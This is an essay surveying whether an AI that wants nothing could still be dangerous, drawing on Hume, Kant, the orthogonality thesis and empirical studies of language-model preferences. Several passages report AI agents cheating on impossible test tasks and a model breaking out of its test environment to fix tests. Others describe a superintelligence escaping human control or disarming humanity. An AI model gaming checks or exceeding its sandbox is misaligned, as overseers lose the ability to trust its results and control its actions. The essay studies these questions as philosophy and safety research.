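It is less clear what the Kantian reasoner would choose to do, and the content skeptic is right to ask. Kant's test accepts or rejects maxims, and in his examples the maxims come from what people want, such as more money or a loan. A mind that wanted nothing might have no maxims to test. Kant's partial answer is that the law can itself supply an end. A person can make the pursuit of his own happiness into a law only if he includes the happiness of others, which gives him a reason to help them even if he feels no sympathy. But this argument starts from his desire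 to be happy, a desire that Kant attributes to every finite being but that a pure reasoner need not have.

A Kantian machine would not be especially obedient either. If a ruler ordered it to give false evidence against an honourable man, it would refuse, and threatening to destroy it would not change its mind because it would have no love of life. So even a machine without desires might obstruct people, which the no-drive argument was supposed to rule out.

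### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Sasha Mudd brought Hume and Kant into the debate about AI in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, Mudd argues that people who equate intelligence with optimisation, meaning finding the best way to reach a given goal, are taking Hume's side. She worries that people served by optimising machines will lose confidence in "the older, harder activity of asking what ends deserve our allegiance". Downes disagrees with her and complains that she leaves out the moral sense that Hume thought people also have.

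Even if Mudd is right that real intelligence includes asking about ends, a machine that never asks about them could still be very good at achieving its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean this kind of skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis reads: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

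Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, like the two axes of a graph, so an agent can vary along one without varying along the other. He imagines a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another calculates digits of pi forever, and a third makes as many paperclips as it can. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

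The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then argue as though they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The thesis also assumes that the agent has some final goal, so it does not support the idea that a machine would have none.

Hume's theory would support the thesis, because if beliefs never produce motives, no amount of learning can force a goal on anyone. But Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong:

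1. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
2. An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate by themselves.
3. Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, and still direct it at any goal they chose.

Bostrom also borrows a character from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else, but he still makes the same choice about the Tuesday after. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

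Bostrom deals with moral facts in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an agent could be superb at finding means while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Kant could agree with this much, since his poisoner is good at finding means. The thesis is easy to defend because Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes judging ends. The dispute is then over whether a machine could be extremely good at finding means without being able to judge ends.

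### Would it question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2022) think that Bostrom's definition of intelligence creates a problem for the argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality premise, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon find that the first premise relies on a general notion of intelligence, while the second needs only an instrumental one. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

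People can ask whether their goals are sensible, and an AI with greater general intelligence than theirs should be able to ask this too. The objection is that it would then see that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that a very intelligent machine could reconsider its goals, but replies that this is different from having a motive to change them. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a change of goal by its effect on paperclip production, and giving up the goal would mean fewer paperclips. The machine might write excellent papers on ethics and have no motive to act on them. If Dung is right, "intelligence" can mean general intelligence in both premises, and the argument that Müller and Cannon criticise becomes valid again.

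However, people do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. But then people who become vegetarian, or monks who take a vow of poverty, would be doing so as a means of getting food and air, which is hard to believe. The other, more plausible explanation is that humans and AI systems are very different, and goals may be independent of intelligence in AI even if they aren't in us.

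Dung's reply relies on Hume's theory by assuming that something can motivate a superintelligence only by serving goals it already has. Bostrom said that his thesis does not need Hume's theory, but Dung's defence of the thesis does. Müller and Cannon's side has to show that judging a goal worthless can by itself weaken an agent's motivation to pursue it, and Dung's side has to refute this.

Dung reports a more empirical argument by the American philosopher Peter Railton. Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that learned enough to become superintelligent would normally develop moral sensitivity too, and engineers could not easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the rest of the system.

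Railton does not strictly contradict Bostrom, because he does not say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But he does threaten the use of Bostrom's thesis as a warning, since few people would worry about a possibility that almost never came about. Dung again replies that moral understanding is not moral motivation. This seems too quick, because by "responsive" Railton may mean a readiness to act as well as an ability to give correct answers. But Railton needs evidence that moral understanding and motivation are linked in machines, and evidence from psychopaths may not show this, because their brains developed in a human way.

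Dung thinks a successful critic would have to show that certain abilities cannot be learned without certain goals. He doubts that anyone can show this, because engineers who train a system by reward can make it good at pursuing almost any reward they specify. He leaves open whether that also holds for the very wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

### Moral knowledge and the amoralist

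The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström set out an argument in 2018 that relies on three positions in moral philosophy. In Dung's account, it goes as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. (This is motivational internalism.)
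4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On a separate question, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposing view, externalism. Dung warns that realists are more likely to be externalists, so we cannot multiply the percentages to find how many specialists are both realists and internalists. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% hold both views.

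Many internalists accept only a weaker version, on which a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Korsgaard, for example, says only that reasons must be able to motivate *rational* persons. A superintelligence might not be rational in her sense, however good it was at making plans. Some internalists also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, so a slight reluctance to kill would do little to restrain a machine with a strong enough desire to make paperclips.

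Dung argues that Häggström's conclusion fails even on the strong version of internalism. The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but does not care about it. A strong internalist can admit that such people exist but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. On this view, when the amoralist calls lying wrong, he is only reporting what other people call wrong, or he does not fully understand the word.

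A superintelligence might declare killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it never made a genuine moral judgement, but classifying its state of mind this way would not prevent the killing. Dung thinks Häggström's argument rests on mistaking internalism, a view about what counts as a moral judgement, for a prediction about what intelligence will cause.

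A defender of Häggström could insist that moral knowledge has to include genuine judgement, and that a superintelligence would have such knowledge. But then the second premise becomes much harder to support, because the machine would need to acquire a motive as it acquired knowledge, and its skill at planning does not guarantee that it would. Dung must maintain that a machine could be superintelligent and still understand morality only as the amoralist does. A Kantian would object that such a machine lacks part of reason, but Dung could accept this without giving up his position.

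### A moral machine need not favour humans

If Kant or Häggström is right, people may still not like the result. Dung points out that a moral superintelligence might bring about human extinction if extinction were morally good, though he adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case. In a less extreme case, a machine that worked out the correct treatment of animals might close livestock farms. Bhushan's benevolent superintelligence disarms and governs humanity, and most people would want at least a vote on whether it should.

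Kant's law does not mention humans or give them precedence over other rational beings. According to a related argument in ethics, consistency requires any agent to respect the basic rights of all other agents. Some writers have suggested that AI systems would therefore converge on similar moral principles. A machine persuaded by this argument would respect people because they are agents. It would owe the same respect to other machines that were agents, but it is unclear what it would owe to a newborn baby.

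### What people expect of a smarter machine

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether ordinary people think intelligence brings morality with it. They ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants and registered their plans in advance. In one experiment, 695 people in the UK read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The description said experts had rated the character very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated the more intelligent characters as more moral, whether human or machine.

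Participants might have taken "moral" to mean only that OmegaAI knew the rules, so Myers and Everett divided morality into competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and motivation, such as caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these were. This is close to Bostrom's definition.

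In one of these experiments, 362 people rated how motivated an AI or human character of low intelligence was to act morally, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent. On average, they thought the more intelligent character was more motivated to act morally. The average rise, divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, was 1.07 for the AI (a large effect by the usual conventions) and 0.56 for the human (a medium one).

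Another 365 people used a slider to say directly how much the jump in intelligence would change the character. Zero meant no change.

| Expected change after the jump in intelligence | AI (effect size) | Human (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants thus expected a smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results for danger varied across the experiments, and the AI's rated danger fell slightly in the before-and-after experiment. The results for morality were much more consistent, but they come from questionnaires about invented characters, answered mostly by British people, and no participant had to trust OmegaAI with anything.

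The expectation that a very intelligent machine would be moral has some basis in experience. Myers and Everett note growing evidence that more capable AI systems agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to developers deliberately training systems to behave well, and say that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. People who attribute the improvement to intelligence might see less need for that training.

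Philosophers who discuss paperclip machines have intuitions of this sort too. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) suggests that such thought experiments reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI. The experiments with OmegaAI raise a similar problem for the hopeful intuitions, because participants read only that the machine had become better at achieving its goals and supplied the concern for fairness themselves.

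## What would count as a desire in a machine

Hume and Kant disagreed about what reason can do by itself, but the no-drive argument also assumes that an AI would have only reason. Whether that is true depends on how engineers build the AI and on what counts as a desire. Philosophers have defined desire in several ways, mostly with people and animals in mind, and their definitions give different results for machines.

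### Five accounts of desire

The most popular account defines a desire by the actions it leads to. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, someone wants a thing if she tends to act in ways that would get it if her beliefs were true. A woman who wants tea and believes there is some in the cupboard tends to open the cupboard. If her flatmate has finished the tea, she still counts as wanting it, because opening the cupboard would have got her tea if her belief had been true.

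This definition seems to exclude some desires and include some things that are not desires. A completely paralysed man can want tea, although he can do nothing to get it. Conversely, Warren Quinn imagined having a strange urge to switch on any radio he saw that was off, with no interest in hearing it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood would say that such a person is disposed to act but has no genuine attraction to what he does.

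Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define a second account, interpretationism, as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. It doesn't matter what is inside the system or whether it is conscious. The definition may be too broad, since we could say that a thermometer wants to show the right temperature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a tool would.

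Timothy Schroeder ties desire to learning. When a thirsty rat finds that pressing a lever brings water, a signal in its brain makes it more likely to press the lever again. On Schroeder's view, to want water is to represent it in a way that sets off this learning signal. The urge to act and the pleasure of drinking are normal effects of the desire, but the desire could exist without them.

Others define desire by pleasure. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to come about, so a machine that felt nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, object that someone could want to do her duty, as Kant described, without enjoying it. They add that if aliens visited us, we could probably tell that they had desires before we knew whether they felt anything. Another difficulty is that many philosophers explain pleasure by desire,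 for example by calling an experience pleasant if the person having it wants it to continue. Anyone who accepts this cannot also define desire by pleasure without circularity.

The enactive account, which comes from biology, is the most demanding. A living cell has to take in food to survive, but it also has to maintain a boundary with its surroundings or it will dissolve. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had a body of this sort, whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that it would last. A chatbot has nothing like this at stake, because its words don't affect whether it holds together.

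Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats when it does. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a robot would care about existing first and our goals second, so its self-preservation would not be the instrumental goal that Hinton described.

A difficulty for this account is that people care about things that do nothing for their own survival, and some die for them. Enactivists do recognise self-maintaining patterns above the level of the individual body. But the more they rely on such patterns to explain what people care about, the less obvious it is that a machine would need a body to care about things itself.

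### Four machines

The table applies the five accounts to four machines. The chess engine is the classic kind, which looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The text predictor is a neural network that has had only pretraining. The language-model agent is a similar network that has also had reward training and has tools for carrying out tasks.

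| A desire is | Thermostat | Chess engine | Text predictor | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a disposition to act | On a loose reading | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| what best explains behaviour | No | Yes | Only for characters it writes | Yes |
| what drives reward learning | No | No | No | At most during training |
| a disposition to feel pleasure | No | No | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| the concern of a self-maintaining body | No | No | No | No |

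A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns on the heating when its sensor reads 17. This would warm the room if the reading were correct, which is nearly all that Stalnaker requires of a desire. A defender of his account can demand more varied behaviour. A person who wanted a warmer room would shut the window or fetch a heater if the boiler failed, but the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. An interpretationist can explain everything the thermostat does by describing its switch and sensor, and so has no need to mention desires.

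The chess engine is different because nobody could follow its millions of calculations during a game. Its opponent does much better by assuming that it wants to win and will protect its queen. The engine therefore wants something according to the first two accounts, even though it deals only with a chessboard.

The text predictor is the hardest case. When asked to continue a story about a jealous husband, it produces the words of a man who wants his wife to stay. We need the husband's desires to explain those words, but the same network would produce a character with different desires if given a different story.

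Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents can have desires. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town where researchers gave each character a language model, a written description and a file of memories. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed this goal and the character's important memories to the language model, which produced plans for the day. The character then met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

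All these conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on the first two accounts, and also on the popular view that a desire is an inner representation with the right effects on behaviour. In Smallville the representation is an English sentence in a file that anyone can open and read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a theory that models desire closely on the human brain might rule the agents out. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models could plausibly have even the intentions needed to mean anything by their words.

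Where a goal came from doesn't settle whether it is a desire. People get hunger from their genes and many of their ambitions from their parents, so it isn't enough for a sceptic to reply that a programmer wrote the goal and could delete it in a second. A better objection is that the language model was only writing the part of someone who wanted a party, as it might write the part of the jealous husband. But the simulated guests in Smallville received invitations, whereas nothing in a story happens outside the text.

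The no-drive argument's first premise is therefore true of present AI on the enactive account, and may be true on the pleasure account. But the argument needs a different account of desire, because an agent that booked every room in a hotel for its party would leave other travellers with nowhere to sleep whether or not it cared about the party.

### How a reward changes behaviour

The Smallville goal was a written instruction, but reinforcement learning can give a system a tendency that nobody wrote down. Suppose a model can answer a sum either by working it out, which always gives the right answer, or by guessing, which never does. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

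The model has a score for each action, *w* for working it out and *g* for guessing. The probability that it works the sum out is

P = e^w / (e^w + e^g).

Both scores start at 0, so P is 0.5. After each attempt, a simple policy-gradient rule, which shifts probability towards actions that earned reward, changes the scores. It raises the chosen action's score by the reward times (1 minus that action's probability) and lowers the other score by the same amount. This example uses a step size of 1, which is far larger than engineers would choose.

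On its first attempt the model happens to work out the sum and earns 1. The rule adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to *w* and takes 0.5 from *g*. If the model works out the next sum too, the rule adds 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 to *w* and takes 0.27 from *g*.

| | *w* | *g* | Probability of working it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one rewarded attempt | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| After two rewarded attempts | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |

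If the model had guessed, the reward of 0 would have left both scores unchanged. A real language model has no separate scores for working and guessing, only billions of adjustable numbers. But the principle is the same, and no part of it involves telling the model that right answers are good.

### Why Butlin thinks that text predictors lack goals

After enough of these steps, the model almost always works out its sums, which looks like a small desire on the first account. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, would deny that the model has a goal. He thinks a system has a goal only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Each sum in the example is unrelated to the one before, so the model has learned which action is rewarded but not how to get from one situation to a better one.

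Butlin contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the feedback on each output is the correct answer. AlexNet learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each attempt, the training procedure compared its output with the correct label, then supplied another picture. AlexNet's output had no effect on which picture came next, so it had no opportunity to learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin says that it performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

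Compare a system that learns to play a video game in which picking up a key earns nothing and opening a door with it earns 10 points. Many such systems estimate the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation, an estimate written Q. After each action the system works out an error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

R is the reward just received, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action now available, and γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the system corrects each by half the error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. Picking up the key brought no reward itself, but the system now favours doing so because it leads to opening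 the door.

Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training because the network's predictions don't affect the text that comes next. Butlin concludes that networks with only this training lack goals, even though people later use them to write long passages in which each word affects the next. To produce a word for the sake of later words, a network would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs and the whole sequence was evaluated in some way. A model rewarded for completing long tasks has had this kind of training.

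On this view, a system's history matters as well as its behaviour. Butlin considers a network that learned by supervised training to copy a goal-directed system perfectly. He says it would not be an agent, because its own training did not respond to the results of its actions. By contrast, a reward-trained system keeps its goals after engineers stop its learning. Schroeder's account seems to imply that the reward-trained system would not keep its goals, because once learning has stopped, none of its representations can set off a learning signal.

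Butlin's distinction is more useful for deciding what a machine is than for deciding whether it is harmless. The perfect copy would pick up the key and open the door just as the original did. People's writing is full of plans and schemes, and a network that predicts it well can produce plans too. Butlin does not claim that a text predictor will never act as though it wanted something.

### The reward and what the system pursues

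A system trained by reward may seem to want reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal" (quoted in *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*). In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, the blogger Cheung uses the mathematician Timothy Gowers's definition of a want as outward behaviour that we can reasonably think of as fulfilling an aim. Cheung infers that since training makes a model very good at getting the reward, the model wants it.

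We cannot infer a desire from rewarded behaviour alone. Suppose a father praises his daughter whenever her bedroom floor is clear. She may come to like a tidy room, come to like praise, or learn to push everything under the bed. All three would earn the same praise, so he will learn which it is only when something changes, for instance when he starts looking under the bed.

In the same way, engineers who reward a model when its program passes the tests may get a model that tries to write good programs, one that tries to pass tests by any means, or one that tries to please whoever is grading. The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but several aims could produce that behaviour.

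Some systems may end up pursuing the reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* treats this as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that developers could satisfy cheaply, because an AI that wanted only a high score would be content if someone gave it one. Cheung describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test. The test's makers estimate that between 30% and 40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. We would expect this if they were pursuing the score, though an agent that never gives up might do the same.

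It is debatable whether reward is a good general model of goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among its dogmas the hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing a reward signal.

### Testing whether preferences are coherent

If the reward doesn't reveal what a model pursues, researchers have to look at the model itself. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Most experiments concern the dispositions.

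Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

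P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

A model that preferred a parrot to a horse, a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a parrot would have circular preferences, which no set of utilities could describe. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

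Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a five-point scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o picked that option for every pair, but a ranking of countries reappeared on a four-point scale without it. The same paper found that reversing the order of the answer options in survey questions, or asking for numbers instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

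Coin tosses would not produce a stable ranking, so the neutral answers do not show that the forced choices were random. They do suggest that the ranking may reflect a slight leaning that the model would never act on if it had an alternative. Later researchers have changed their methods accordingly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" and counts those answers separately.

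A coherent ranking is also weak evidence of desire, because a model can rank things consistently without wanting the ones it puts first. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues asked models to rank organisations and other entities alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. Models may also copy people's rankings. One experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that two currencies were worth the same and that people preferred 28 units of one to 26 of the other. That preference is no reason to favour either currency, because 28 is more than 26, but the models still followed the human choice.

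### Testing whether preferences guide action

A desire should affect what its owner does when nobody is asking about it. Slama and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities, then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice closely matched their own rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The models also more often refused to give advice about entities they ranked low.

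The results were much weaker when the models had to work to benefit an entity. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for the entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Longer tasks with tools showed no sign of an effect.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then had each model write pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model ranked that outcome high in one prompt of each pair and low in the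 other. Judges compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the piece written for the high-ranked outcome.

| Versions compared | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
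| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

An even split would be 50%, so offering the models what they had said they preferred made no detectable difference, although simply asking them for effort made a large one. In their companion post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman and Zhou argue that we show we value one thing over another by working harder for it, and that a model can't show this by choosing between two options.

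This is good evidence against treating the rankings as strong desires, but it doesn't show that the models had none. A conscientious translator does the same quality of work whichever charity gets the fee, and a model may treat the sponsor as part of a made-up exercise. The last row of the table also counts against the view that models are indifferent to outcomes, because their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so training may have installed something closer to a motive in this case.

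Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required models to do the task they chose, so that the choice had consequences. Twenty models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order, or writing 20 or 40 comic expansions of acronyms. Models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of writing was equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Given a choice of questions to answer, nearly all preferred ones that would lead to the sort of text they write when told to write whatever they like. That text is very uniform, and a model labelled 336 of 400 such essays "contemplative".

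Companies seem to have little reason to train a model to dislike alphabetising, since customers pay for it. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives do not easily explain them. The models may have picked up the preference in pretraining, because much of the text they learn from includes complaints about dull work. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the models as they were before later training. Either way, the result supports the distinction between what developers reward and what a model chooses.

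Models are also poor at reporting their own preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how likely it was that a patient had a disease, and separately whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they inferred how heavily each model weighted each kind of mistake. For example, if missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who cannot defer should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10%. The models' decisions fitted such weights fairly well, but all the models struggled to state the weights they were using. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games played for money, where preferences fitted to models' answers to questions did not match how much the models earned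 for themselves in play.

Developers can also deliberately train a preference into a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that further training gave a model a chosen attitude to financial risk, and that its later choices closely matched that attitude.

### A preference inside the network

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an internal representation of preferences. They had two models choose between tasks thousands of times and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then searched the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers for each piece of text, for a weighted sum that would predict the utilities. They found one that worked even for topics they had left out of the search.

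A sum that predicts preferences might only be tracking the topic, so the researchers also tested whether changing it would change the model's choices. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they pushed the activity along this direction while the network read the first task and against it while the network read the second. As they varied the push from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. This is much better evidence than a ranking because it shows that the representation helps produce the choice, though it doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

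When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the same representation scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists' theory of preference assumes a single agent making choices. A network that can play many characters fits this assumption badly. Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying set of preferences that all the characters shared and found no clear sign of one. A developer who has measured what the helpful assistant prefers may therefore know little about what the same network will choose when prompted to play another character.

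## Whether a machine can reason well and want nothing

Hume's pure reasoner would never answer a question, because it wants nothing. A pocket calculator wants nothing either, but it gives the right answer whenever someone presses the keys. The user supplies the motive. Some researchers want to build advanced AI that works the same way, reasoning for people without wanting anything itself.

### Tools and agents

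Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early case that a machine can reason well and want nothing in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his review of a charity devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the charity assumed such an AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick her.

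Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent both first use their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that it was a category error to say a tool "wants" something. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question but saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

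One objection was that an AI might have to act in order to gather the data it needs. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend that people collect more. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on an online forum, raises another problem. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she has. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could give this advice without wanting power, and she would turn it into an agent by following the advice.

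### Why people build agents anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. People want to be at a place more than they want directions to it. Human approval is also slow. If it takes half the time of each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, people at first improved on the programs by choosing among their suggestions, but from about 2007 their choices increasingly lost games.

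Gwern's second reason is that thinking well involves choosing what to compute. A program can do better if it chooses which parts of a picture to examine closely, which examples to learn from and how long to work on a question. A medical trial can yield more information from the same number of patients if more of them are assigned to the treatments that are hardest to assess. Gwern adds that an agent could always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

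That argument doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage would be. The examples show that a good reasoner needs some standard for what is worth computing, which Minsky's aimless logical system lacked. But a program can spend extra computation on a blurry corner of an X-ray without preferring any outcome in the hospital. The difficulty arises when the program's choices have effects outside the computer. Ordering a laboratory experiment or renting more computers may also improve an answer, and both affect other people.

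*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers probably couldn't build a docile tool even if they wanted one, because training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If that is right, building a machine without goals may require a different kind of training.

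### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed such a training method. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

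By one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to assign accurate probabilities to picture labels does not.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what caused the data and gives each theory a weight:

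weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories therefore start with more weight, and theories that fit the data gain weight relative to the others. The second part, the inference machine, answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions using these weights.

Suppose two theories could explain a chemist's records about a compound. Theory A takes 10 bits to write down and theory B takes 12, so A starts with four times B's weight. The records have a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true, which cancels A's advantage and leaves each theory with a weight of 0.5. The chemist asks whether the compound will explode if she heats it. The chance is 2% under A and 60% under B, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.31, or 31%. A model trained in the ordinary way might have settled on theory A and answered 2%.

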